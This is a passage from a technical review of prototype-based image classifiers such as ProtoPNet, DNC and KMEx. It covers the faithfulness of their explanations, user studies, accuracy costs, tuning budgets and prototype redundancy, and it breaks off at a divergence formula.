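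Other designs leave similar gaps, according to Elhadri and colleagues. ProtoConcepts, which shows several patches for each prototype, helps rule out wrong guesses, but users still have to work out what the patches have in common. LucidPPN, a network that processes colour separately, can show whether the colour matched but doesn't distinguish shape from texture. A language model that accepts images could describe each prototype in words, but its description would reflect the features it detects in the patch, and the classifier may have used different features.

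### Whether the highlighted patch produced the score

ProtoPNet also highlights where in the photograph each match lies. It enlarges a grid of similarities into a heat map, which is accurate only if each patch embedding describes just the corresponding square of pixels. In a deep encoder, every layer mixes information from neighbouring positions, so a patch embedding can depend on pixels far outside its square, possibly on the whole image.

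Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the highlighting by deleting pixels. If a heat map is right, removing its brightest pixels should greatly reduce the similarity. They removed up to 2% of each image in small steps and compared the enlarged grid with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), the method that *This looks more like that* introduced. PRP traces a similarity score back through the layers of the encoder to individual pixels. The table gives the average share of the similarity that survived the deletions in test images, with a ResNet50 encoder, so lower values mean better highlighting:

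| Network and images | Enlarged grid | PRP |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds (cropped) | 71% | 60.5% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 68% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95% | 65% |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5% | 71% |

For ProtoTree, deleting the highlighted pixels hardly affected the similarity, so the highlighting was mostly in the wrong place. For ProtoPNet on the birds, the difference was fairly small. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs were cropped around the bird, so even an inaccurate heat map was likely to cover something relevant.

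Wrong highlighting can also make a network look worse than it is. With the enlarged grid, 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches in test images showed almost none of the bird, but 0.5% did with PRP. A user might have rejected this network for relying on background such as branches and sky when it was in fact using the birds.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) left the highlighted box untouched and altered only the pixels outside it, searching for changes that would lower the prototype's similarity. If the similarity depended only on the box, it would not change. In ProtoPNet, the similarity of the best-matching prototype fell by 23.7% on average. Accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 68.2%, but this is weaker evidence because other prototypes may legitimately match parts of the bird outside that box.

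The effect varied with the network's design. ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0% with a VGG16 encoder, in which each patch embedding draws on a smaller area. Similarity fell by 3.4% in TesNet, a related network that compares patches with prototypes by projection instead of distance. Removing TesNet's special loss terms did not make it more vulnerable, so Sacha and colleagues suspect that the type of comparison explains the difference. If they are right, distance itself contributes to the problem in ProtoPNet.

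They also proposed two remedies:

- Masking covers random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, so that the network learns to recognise parts without their surroundings.
- An alignment loss passes each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out. It then penalises any difference between the two similarity maps.

Together they reduced the fall in similarity on the bird photographs from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 76.5%. Masking alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. On photographs of cars, masking alone made no difference, so the alignment loss was necessary there. It adds about 40% to the training time. These remedies lowered accuracy far less than adversarial training did, but they address a narrower problem. A correctly placed box shows the user which pixels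 mattered, but not what the encoder detected in them.

Xu-Darme and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own improvement. They found that some matches remained unintelligible even with accurate highlighting, and they argue that basing decisions on distances in the embedding space does not guarantee interpretability. Neither group tested its improved explanations on people.

### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

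In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first studies of how people use ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's explanations. They recruited 950 participants online, most of whom knew little about machine learning, for 19 studies of 50 people each. They used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

For comparison, the study included two methods that produce heat maps. Grad-CAM computes its heat map from an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, and its heat map shows that evidence.

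In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four different species and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers only photographs that the networks had classified correctly:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen from four |
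|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information. People accepted its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones by 19.6 percentage points, the largest difference among the four methods, and in the second task they did about twice as well as guessing. But they accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, so a doctor who used such explanations to catch a network's errors would miss many of them.

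Grad-CAM did better than both prototype networks on the second task, which is also awkward for the built-in view. However, when the network that Grad-CAM was explaining was wrong, participants found the correct species only 26.4% of the time, and Kim and colleagues did not run that test with the prototype networks. The interface also differed for each method. For ProtoTree, participants saw the network's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves, because pilot tests had shown that the full process was overwhelming.

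*HIVE* also tested Hoffmann's condition more directly, by asking people to rate how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06. Part of the reason may be that the displayed matches all had high scores. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993, which leaves little variation for the ratings to correlate with.

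The evidence that ProtoPNet's similarity judgements differ from people's is weaker than people often assume. In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, with p-values of 0.49 and 0.12, and conclude that there is a gap. They treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because the most similar prototype has rank 1. The p-values match a calculation with ten data points, where even a correlation of −0.6 would not be significant. The −0.52 could therefore reflect moderate agreement that the study was too small to confirm. Elhadri and colleagues cite *HIVE* as showing a clear mismatch, which fits its ProtoTree result better than its ProtoPNet one.

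*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the *HIVE* questions because people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class, so participants did not see the network's calculation. This second objection is fair if the explanation includes the scores. But if participants had seen them, they could have found the network's answer by picking the largest total, without looking at the birds. Hiding the scores tests whether the pictures themselves explain anything, which sceptics doubt.

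Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing their results. People can evidently value an explanation without being able to use it to find errors, so satisfaction ratings are poor evidence that an explanation works.

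### User studies since 2024

Most later studies test whether people can tell which class the network chose. In the small ProtoConcepts survey, participants were right more often with several patches per prototype than with ProtoPNet's single patches. Showing several patches is therefore one of the few replies to the sceptics that a user study supports.

*InfoDisent* (2024), which explains image classifiers by prototypical parts, used the same kind of question. Participants saw an image with explanations for the network's two most probable classes and had to pick the one it predicted. They did significantly better than chance on both ImageNet and the bird photographs, and about as well as people had done with ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN. People also beat chance at this task with explanations from *EPIC* (2025), which finds prototypes for networks that have already been trained, so on this measure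 prototypes computed after training can inform people too.

*ProDG* (2026) used an easier comparison, between an explanation from the classes that the image activated most strongly and one from randomly selected classes. Participants chose the better match significantly more often than chance on ImageNet and found the birds harder. A random class is usually easy to reject, so success on this task is weaker evidence than telling two similar classes apart. Beating chance is also a low standard in all these studies, because with enough answers a 55% success rate would be statistically significant.

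*InfoDisent* and *EPIC* both revisited misplaced trust. In *InfoDisent*, participants were significantly less overconfident than they would have been if they had guessed at random. *EPIC* reports that people recognised the network's correct predictions with significant confidence. *HIVE*'s participants also recognised correct predictions, but had difficulty with the wrong ones.

*CoProNN* (2024) compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the network's prediction, which is closer to how someone would use such a system. Its explanations describe which concepts are present in an image and which are absent. Among 34 participants, there was a trend towards more accurate classification with explanations, and 20 said they understood the explanations without further instructions. The sample is small and the trend does not establish a difference, but this design measures whether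 explanations improve people's decisions.

*DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 people 42 questions each about part prototypes. Half of the questions were close to Hoffmann's condition. In these, participants studied several image patches illustrating one prototype and then looked for it in a new photograph, choosing among four marked regions or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region where the network had located the prototype, so a good score would mean that people and the network agree about what the prototype is. The other questions asked whether the patches for one prototype showed a consistent part. On photographs of cars, *DisParQ* received significantly better ratings than one of its competitors. On PartImageNet, which contains more varied objects, people rated all three methods similarly low.

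When a prototype mixes two things, a developer can ask users to separate them. In the study design of *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users mark prototypes that look inconsistent, then sort the patches of each marked prototype into two groups. The network replaces the prototype with two new ones, which the users judge again. Elhadri and colleagues warn, however, that human feedback can lower accuracy when the network relies on features that don't match people's intuitions. They also note that researchers seldom test explanations with experts doing real tasks, because it takes so much money and effort.

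### Whole-image centroids

Nearly all of this evidence concerns part prototypes, and some of the objections don't apply to networks that compare whole images, such as Deep Nearest Centroids and KMEx. Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded such networks from their tests because a single embedding represents the entire image, so there is no patch to highlight wrongly. But whole-image explanations are less specific. A user who learns that one photograph of a woodpecker lies close to another doesn't know whether the head, the wings or the tree trunk made them close.

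The objection about the encoder applies fully to centroids. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet, but with the same kinds of encoder that centroid methods use, and a whole-image embedding could carry traces of compression just as a patch embedding can. KMEx also represents each centroid by the closest training image, but measures distance to the centroid itself. If that image lies some way from the centroid, the user compares two photographs that the classifier never compared. Deep Nearest Centroids avoids this problem when it uses projection.

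User studies of whole-input prototypes are harder to find, and one comes from another field, reinforcement learning. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested explanations of a program that drives a simulated racing car and justifies its actions by comparison with typical situations. Two groups of 25 people rated how well the prototypes represented each action, and the study examined whether they could predict what the program would do. In familiar situations, the two groups gave similar ratings. However, a racing program has only a few actions, such as steering or braking, and people already know when a driver should take them. Telling 200 bird species apart by their nearest centroids is a much harder test of whether inputs that are close in the latent space also seem similar to people.

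## What joint training costs in accuracy and computation

Rudin argues that a search among equally accurate models will often find an interpretable one. To test this for prototypes, researchers train two networks with the same encoder on the same images, one with a softmax head and one with prototypes, and compare their accuracy on new images. The results range from 2.9 percentage points in favour of the prototypes to 13.4 points against them. The table gives the main comparisons, with accuracy in per cent:

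| Method | Images | Encoder | Softmax head | Prototypes | Runs | Baseline trained by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | VGG16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | VGG19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | DenseNet121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | DenseNet161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
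| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | ResNet34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds, cropped | ResNet152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 3 | Chen and colleagues |
| DNC | CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 95.55 | 95.78 | 3 | Wang and colleagues |
| DNC | ImageNet | ResNet50 | 76.20 | 76.49 | 3 | Wang and colleagues |
| DNC | ImageNet | ResNet101 | 77.52 | 77.80 | 3 | Wang and colleagues |
| DNC | ImageNet | Swin-B | 83.36 | 83.68 | 3 | Wang and colleagues |
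| ProtoPNet | SVHN house numbers | ResNet34 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 5 | developers of KMEx |
| KMEx | SVHN house numbers | ResNet34 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 5 | developers of KMEx |
| ProtoPNet | STL-10 | ResNet34 | 91.8 | 88.1 | 5 | developers of KMEx |
| KMEx | STL-10 | ResNet34 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 5 | developers of KMEx |
| ProtoPNet | STL-10 | ResNet34 | 86.1 | 72.7 | 5 | Boubekki and Clemmensen |
| ProtoPNet | CUB-200 birds | ResNet34 | 79.1 | 66.4 | 5 | Boubekki and Clemmensen |
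| KMEx | CUB-200 birds | ResNet34 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 5 | Boubekki and Clemmensen |

In each row, the same group trained both networks, but it may have put more effort into its own method. ProtoPNet's two worst results come from a paper that recommends computing prototypes after training, and Ahcène Boubekki co-wrote both that paper and the one that introduced KMEx. But the KMEx paper reports that ProtoPNet beat the standard network on house numbers, so not all of its results count against ProtoPNet.

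### Gains and losses on the same encoder

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, ProtoPNet gained accuracy with the two VGG encoders, which had the weakest baselines, and lost between 2.1 and 3.5 points with the three strongest encoders. Repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. On the 5,794 test photographs, a loss of 3.5 points means about 200 more mistakes.

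Chen and colleagues made up for the loss by adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets with different encoders, which reached 84.8% accuracy. The combined network is a reasonable option for someone who wants prototypes and high accuracy, but it has 6,000 prototypes. Adding the scores of three softmax networks would probably raise their accuracy too, so the result doesn't show that prototypes can be used without losing accuracy.

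DNC's gains on ImageNet are much smaller, between 0.24 and 0.32 points, but Wang and colleagues found them with every encoder in their main tests, including two sizes of Swin, a more recent design than ResNet. They found similar gains with two smaller encoders. With ResNet50, the gain was 0.29 points, or 145 of the 50,000 test images, and the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1 points. With the same encoder on CIFAR-10, the gain was 23 of 10,000 images, which is harder to distinguish from chance. In tests by Sit and colleagues, PB&J was slightly less accurate than the standard network on CIFAR-10, at 95.0% against 95.2%.

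DNC gained more in segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The usual score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, a standard segmentation network called FCN scored 39.9%. Replacing only its head with sub-centroids raised the score to 41.1%, and also starting from an encoder trained as a DNC on ImageNet raised it to 42.3%. Each image has thousands of labelled pixels, so each batch provides many examples per class for clustering.

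KMEx changes accuracy least, as expected, because it keeps the encoder. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* reports that its accuracy differed from the base network's by −0.3 to +0.1 points across seven datasets. In the same tests, ProtoPNet gained 1.8 points on house numbers and 1.3 on line drawings, matched the base network on two easy datasets, and lost 0.4 to 3.7 points on the other three. This version of ProtoPNet averaged patch embeddings to get prototypes of whole images, so its results don't show how comparing parts affects accuracy. The paper also states that FLINT was worse than the base network on every dataset, but its table lists 87.3% for FLINT and 86.5% for the base network on the line drawings.

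### Why ProtoPNet scored 79.2% in one test and 66.4% in another

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the bird photographs with a ResNet34 encoder and ten prototypes per species, and so did Boubekki and Clemmensen. The two groups' scores differ by 12.8 points for ProtoPNet but only 3.2 for the standard network, so whatever changed between the two tests hurt ProtoPNet much more.

Cropping probably accounts for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues cut each photograph down to the box around the bird, which the dataset provides. They also used augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Boubekki and Clemmensen describe neither step. With three other encoders, Chen and colleagues also trained ProtoPNets on uncropped photographs, so we can estimate the effect of cropping:

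| Encoder | Cropped | Uncropped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 72.7% | 5.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1% | 75.7% | 4.4 |

If ResNet34 lost a similar amount, ProtoPNet would score about 74% on uncropped photographs. That leaves 7 or 8 points to explain.

The accuracy on training images suggests two further causes. The ProtoPNet in the 2026 test overfitted on the birds, classifying 99.4% of its training photographs correctly but only 66.4% of the test photographs. The dataset has 5,994 training photographs, or about three for each of the 2,000 prototypes, so a prototype could easily represent a peculiarity of a few pictures. Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, and its absence would hurt ProtoPNet if the prototypes make overfitting easier.

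On STL-10, the same paper reports the opposite problem. ProtoPNet correctly classified only 74.2% of the training images and 72.7% of the test images. A lack of augmentation can't explain a failure to fit the training images. The KMEx paper had reported 88.1% on this dataset with the same type of encoder, though with prototypes for whole images. Most likely, some settings, such as the learning rates or the weights of the extra loss terms, were unsuitable for STL-10. They may have been unsuitable for the bird images too.

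The 66.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a classifier must lose by using prototypes. It may be a fair estimate of what a developer gets from ProtoPNet without much tuning, which also matters to someone choosing a method.

### How much the restricted head costs

A distance head has less freedom than a softmax head because its class scores have to come from the prototypes. Wang and colleagues tested variants of DNC on ImageNet with a ResNet101 encoder, changing one setting at a time:

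| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard softmax network | 77.52% |
| DNC with its usual settings | 77.80% |
| DNC with one centroid per class instead of four | 77.31% |
| DNC with no memory of earlier batches | 77.49% |
| DNC with a momentum of 0.99 instead of 0.999 | 77.33% |
| DNC with a momentum of 0.9 | 76.41% |
| DNC with a momentum of 0 | 73.82% |

With one centroid per class, DNC is only 0.21 points less accurate than the softmax network. This gap is our closest measure of the effect of requiring each class vector to be an average of embeddings, because both heads then hold one vector per class and only DNC has this requirement. With two sub-centroids per class, DNC scored 77.54% and matched the softmax baseline.

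Wang and colleagues' own baseline uses one weight vector per class and is about as accurate as DNC with two sub-centroids. This is evidence against their conclusion from the ablation that one weight vector or centre per class is "far from enough" to capture the data.

In the same table, DNC falls below the softmax network when it loses the extra sub-centroids or the memory, or when its momentum is lowered to 0.99. These variants were tested on the same images as the main results, while the baseline used default settings. If the variants' scores guided the choice of settings, DNC had a slight advantage, and a gain of 0.3 points is small enough for that to matter. It seems safe to say that DNC matches a softmax network on ImageNet, but it is less certain that DNC is better.

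Comparing patches instead of whole images restricts the head further. With only the last block of layers, Boubekki and Clemmensen's patch-voting method reached 75.2% accuracy, 3.9 points below the standard network but 8.8 points above their ProtoPNet. Both methods compare vectors from the same encoder layer and use ten prototypes per species, but they combine their patches differently, so the comparison isn't exact. It still suggests that most of ProtoPNet's 12.7-point loss in that test came from how it was trained rather than from comparing patches.

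### Clustering while the encoder changes

Good prototypes are harder to find while the embeddings are still changing. In DNC, Wang and colleagues replaced the Sinkhorn procedure, which divides each class equally among its sub-centroids, with ordinary k-means. Accuracy with a ResNet50 encoder fell from 95.78% to 93.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.91% to 77.86% on CIFAR-100. Both results are well below the softmax network. KMEx applies k-means after training and lost only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, so k-means itself doesn't seem to be the problem. DNC's accuracy may have fallen because k-means can change its clusters sharply from one training step to the next, which gives the encoder an unstable target.

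Estimating the centroids from too few images lowers accuracy even more. DeepNCM, an earlier network, computes one mean per class from each batch. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it scored 72.75% on CIFAR-100, about seven points below the softmax network. With 100 classes, a batch of 128 images would contain only one or two examples of each class, so the means would be very noisy.

There is less direct evidence on how accuracy is affected by the penalties that pull embeddings towards prototypes. Yang and colleagues found that their prototype loss left accuracy on handwritten digits almost unchanged, but digits are an easy task. ProtoPNet's cluster and separation terms could do more harm, because they compete with the classification loss and someone has to choose their weights. If the weights are too large, training will prioritise tight clusters over correct answers. Overly large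 weights could have caused the low training accuracy on STL-10, but so could a bad learning rate. Retraining with different penalty weights and everything else fixed would distinguish the two.

### What projection costs

In DNC, projection, which requires every sub-centroid to be a real training image, lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly, from 76.49% to 76.37%, or by 60 images in 50,000. This drop is close to the normal variation between runs, and the network is still more accurate than the softmax network, which reached 76.20%. However, the encoder had ten more epochs to adapt to the chosen images.

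Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, report that projection may reduce a part-prototype network's accuracy early in training, with the effect settling down later. Developers commonly stop training when accuracy on a validation set no longer improves, so a drop caused by projection could make them stop too soon.

Willard and colleagues therefore measure accuracy just before and just after each projection. They stop training only when neither accuracy has exceeded its previous best for three projections in a row. In ProtoPNet, the last layer can also adjust to the moved prototypes, and Chen and colleagues report that this adjustment improves accuracy further. Projection therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly as long as training continues afterwards.

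### ProtoPNeXt and the effect of tuning

Since 2018, researchers have proposed many successors to ProtoPNet and reported higher accuracy. Willard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ProtoPNet, suspected that better tuning explained some of these gains. They built ProtoPNeXt, a software framework in which the encoder, prototype layer and last layer can be swapped, and gave each version the same computing budget.

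The budget was 12 GPU-days per version: four graphics processors (GPUs) running for three days. Within it, a procedure called Bayesian optimisation chose the settings. It trains a network, records the validation accuracy, and uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next. Willard and colleagues did this with six encoders on uncropped bird photographs. They compared three versions:

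- the original ProtoPNet, which compares patches and prototypes by Euclidean distance;
- the same network with cosine similarity instead of distance;
- a network with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes, whose parts can shift position to fit each image.

Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than distance with all six encoders. The first cosine networks, trained before there were any results to guide the tuning search, were more accurate than the best distance-based networks at the end of it. Tuning alone therefore did not make up for the original design's lower accuracy. Deformable prototypes made little further difference, although earlier work had presented them as an improvement. They also added settings and took longer to reach their best accuracy.

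One possible reason is that ProtoPNet's similarity score flattens as distance grows. Ignoring the small constant in the formula, its slope with respect to the squared distance d² is −1/(d²(d² + 1)). The slope is about −9.1 at d² = 0.1 and about −0.009 at d² = 10, a thousand times flatter. Moving a patch that starts far from every prototype therefore barely changes the classification loss, which leaves only a weak gradient for adjusting it. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so it doesn't flatten with distance in this way.

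With cosine similarity and tuning but no other changes, ProtoPNet set a new accuracy record for prototype networks with two of the six encoders and was competitive with the other four. One ProtoPNeXt model reached 86.2% accuracy on uncropped bird photographs with 253 prototypes. The original ProtoPNets used 2,000 prototypes each and scored between 72.7% and 75.7% on uncropped photographs.

Some of this improvement may come from the encoder. One of the six, a ResNet50, was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, while the others were pretrained on ImageNet. Standard networks also improve with better training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a softmax network with a ResNet50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.48% on the same bird dataset, and DNC reached 85.21%. A fair comparison would give the softmax network the same encoder and 12 GPU-days as the prototype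 network.

Willard and colleagues also searched for networks that were both accurate and easy to interpret. They multiplied accuracy by the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Sparsity is higher when the network uses fewer prototypes. If each prototype is a single patch, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. For 200 species, 2,000 prototypes score 0.10 and 253 score 0.79.
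- Consistency measures how often a prototype matches the same part of the object, such as the head of a bird.
- Stability measures how little the prototype's matches change when someone adds random noise to the image.

Selecting for these scores as well changed accuracy by between +1.3 and −1.5 points with the same computing budget. At least on these measures, developers can get better prototypes with little or no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence for the built-in view, provided the developer has enough computing power for the search.

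Tuning on scarce data also risks overestimating accuracy. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) trained ProtoPNet to classify breast masses as benign or malignant and chose its settings by random search. The chosen network averaged 77.6% accuracy in cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the validation set, but scored 68.5% on the separate test set, about nine points lower. The validation score of the best of many trials tends to be inflated by luck, and the test images may also have been harder.

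### What joint training adds to the encoder

Similar accuracy can hide large differences between encoders. Wang and colleagues trained a softmax network and a DNC on CIFAR-100 using only 20 broad labels, each covering five of the 100 classes. They then tested whether the embeddings also distinguished the 100 finer classes. For each test image, they found the closest training images in the embedding space and checked whether these had the correct fine label. They repeated the test on ImageNet with 127 broad labels. With ResNet50 encoders, the results were:

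| Images | Labels tested | Softmax head | DNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad | 86.21% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 fine | 53.22% | 67.46% |
| ImageNet | 127 broad | 84.29% | 84.39% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 fine | 43.23% | 52.21% |

The two networks were equally accurate on the broad labels used for training, but DNC was 9 to 14 points better on the finer classes, which neither had seen labels for. Its encoder had kept many more of the differences within each broad class.

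The result supports the built-in view against KMEx, since k-means can only group what the encoder has kept. KMEx can match a network's accuracy and still have less varied features from which to choose prototypes. The experiment doesn't show which part of DNC is responsible. Repeating it with one centroid per class would show whether the benefit comes from comparing distances or from having several sub-centroids.

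### Training time, memory and settings

A single training run with centroids need not take much longer than a standard one. Wang and colleagues report that DNC trains about 5% more slowly than a softmax network on ImageNet. The clustering procedure affects training time more. On CIFAR-100, training took 3.7 hours with Sinkhorn iteration and 16.3 hours with k-means. ProtoPNet's extra step is projection, which Chen and colleagues compare to running the images through one more ordinary layer.

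DNC needs a lot of memory during training. With a ResNet50 encoder and a store of 1,000 earlier batches, it used 16 gigabytes on each of eight GPUs for one centroid per class and 26 gigabytes for four. Reducing the store to 400 batches cut memory use with four centroids to 12 gigabytes. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat, since with ResNet101 even a store of 700 batches gave accuracy 0.2 points lower than the full store.

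The trained network takes little computation to run, but it is no smaller than a standard one. Wang and colleagues emphasise that DNC has fewer learnable parameters than a standard ResNet50 (23.51 million against 25.56 million) because it has no softmax head. But it has to store 4,000 sub-centroids of 2,048 numbers each, or 8.2 million numbers, four times as many as the head contained. ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are shorter and contain at most about a million numbers in total.

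The biggest drawback of joint training is often the search for good settings. ProtoPNet needs weights for the cluster cost, the separation cost and the penalty on the last layer, as well as a number of prototypes and a length for each. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* also searched over separate learning rates for the encoder, the added layers and the prototypes. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) adds a weight for a term that keeps prototypes distinct, and tunes when the first projection happens. Like ProtoPNeXt, it uses cosine similarity and chooses settings by Bayesian optimisation, selecting the network with the highest validation accuracy after projection.

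The full ProtoPNeXt budget is 288 GPU-hours for each encoder and version, though the cosine version of ProtoPNet stopped improving after less than 50 hours with two encoders and less than 100 with the other four. DNC has no extra loss terms, but its accuracy depends heavily on the momentum. KMEx avoids this tuning because its only new setting is the number of centroids.

This difference in computation grows with the size of the encoder, because every trial in a search trains the encoder as well as the prototypes. The largest encoder in the comparisons above, Swin-B, has about 88 million parameters. DINOv3 7B, which Avidan and colleagues used without further training, is roughly 80 times as large. At that size, joint training would have to offer a clear benefit, such as the finer distinctions that DNC preserved, to justify even a few training runs.

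## Whether the prototypes shown account for the decision

A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species adds up similarities to 2,000 prototypes, but a user sees only a few of them. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes the usual practice as showing the prototypes with the highest evidence. On the built-in view, prototypes explain a prediction because the network uses them to make it. That is a good reason to show all 2,000, but it doesn't imply that the top few are enough to determine the prediction, or that the network needs every prototype it stores.

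Removing a prototype is one way to test whether a network needs it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a skin-cancer ProtoPNet with 21 prototypes, ten of which the developers wanted to remove. Removing them lowered accuracy substantially. The developers then generated 25 more prototypes and discarded nine of these, which mostly showed background, along with the original ten. The remaining 27 matched the original accuracy. The original network had therefore relied on the ten unwanted prototypes, and an explanation that left them out would have been incomplete.

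### Prototypes that are never the nearest

*Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, which introduced KMEx, proposes a test that needs no removal. It counts a prototype as used if it is the most similar of all the prototypes to at least one training image. With K classes, L prototypes per class and U used prototypes,

unused share = 1 − U / (K · L)

The results were:

| Images | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE | KMEx |
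|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 61.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 58.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 49.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 | 22.1% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| Line drawings | 15.6% | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| CelebA faces | 69.5% | 33.5% | 0.0% |

By this definition, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes were unused on MNIST, and about 28 of 40 were unused on the faces, which the networks classified as male or female.

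K-means almost guarantees that KMEx's share of unused prototypes is zero. Unless a centroid's cluster is empty, the centroid is the nearest in its class to at least one image, so it can count as unused only if every image in its cluster is closer to a centroid of another class. The KMEx paper says that an empty cluster is unlikely with so few prototypes, and reports that the unused share rose on STL-10 when each class had more prototypes.

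The measure is also unfair to ProtoPNet because it counts a prototype as used only if it is the nearest one to some image. KMEx classifies by the nearest prototype alone, but ProtoPNet adds up all the similarities. Suppose two prototypes of a class have similarities of 3.0 and 2.8 to every image of that class. The second is never the nearest, so it counts as unused, yet it contributes nearly half of their total of 5.8. We therefore can't conclude that deleting 30 of the MNIST prototypes would leave every prediction unchanged.

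The high figures probably do indicate a problem, though. Prototypes in this version represent whole images, and projection moves each one onto a training example. Immediately afterwards, it should be the nearest prototype to that example unless another prototype occupies the same point. So either many prototypes were duplicates, or they no longer matched the embeddings by the end of training. The second is possible because training lasted 15 or 35 epochs, with a projection every ten. But the KMEx paper also reports that ProtoPNet's prototypes for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7 visibly lacked variety, which suggests duplication. Boubekki and Clemmensen found that ProtoPNet's prototypes point in nearly the same direction as the embeddings of every class, which also fits duplication. When prototypes are duplicated, the classifier counts the same resemblance several times, and a user learns little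 more from seeing five of them than from seeing one.

### How varied the prototypes are

To measure this overlap, the KMEx paper takes each prototype p, computes its similarity to every prototype including itself, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. It then calculates their entropy H, which is zero when all the probability falls on one prototype and highest when it is spread evenly. The score is

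overlap = (1 / (KL · log KL)) · Σ_p H(p)

and runs from 0, when each prototype resembles only itself, to 1, when all are equally similar. On MNIST, ProtoPNet scored 0.172, ProtoVAE 0.014 and KMEx 0.000.

This score depends heavily on the scale of the embedding space. If 50 prototypes are each at a distance of 1 from all the others, and the similarity is the negative distance, as in KMEx, the score is 0.995, close to the worst possible. Making the same arrangement ten times as large lowers the score to 0.006, although no prototype has become more distinctive relative to the rest.

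The paper's own results show a weakness in the overlap score. Replacing ProtoPNet's prototypes with k-means centroids of the same embeddings made the score worse on six of seven datasets, raising it from 0.172 to 0.335 on MNIST, yet the paper describes the pictures of the new MNIST prototypes as drastically more diverse. It warns that the score is only an internal check, based on each network's own measure of similarity.

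The face photographs allow a better test because they come with labels for 40 attributes. The KMEx paper represented each prototype by its nearest training image and counted how many attributes these images covered. Adding prototypes beyond 12 never took ProtoPNet above 32 attributes. When k-means centroids were used as the prototypes, the number kept rising as more were added, even in ProtoPNet's own embedding space. ProtoPNet's encoder had evidently kept variety that its prototypes missed.

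### Relevance maps

The KMEx paper also compares the pixels that each network relies on. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the general method behind PRP, to trace an output back to the image. After dropping the signs and scaling the values to add up to 1, each pixel r has a share a_r for the prototype network and b_r for an ordinary ResNet34. The difference between the two maps is their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

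divergence = Σ_r a_r · log(a_r / b_r)

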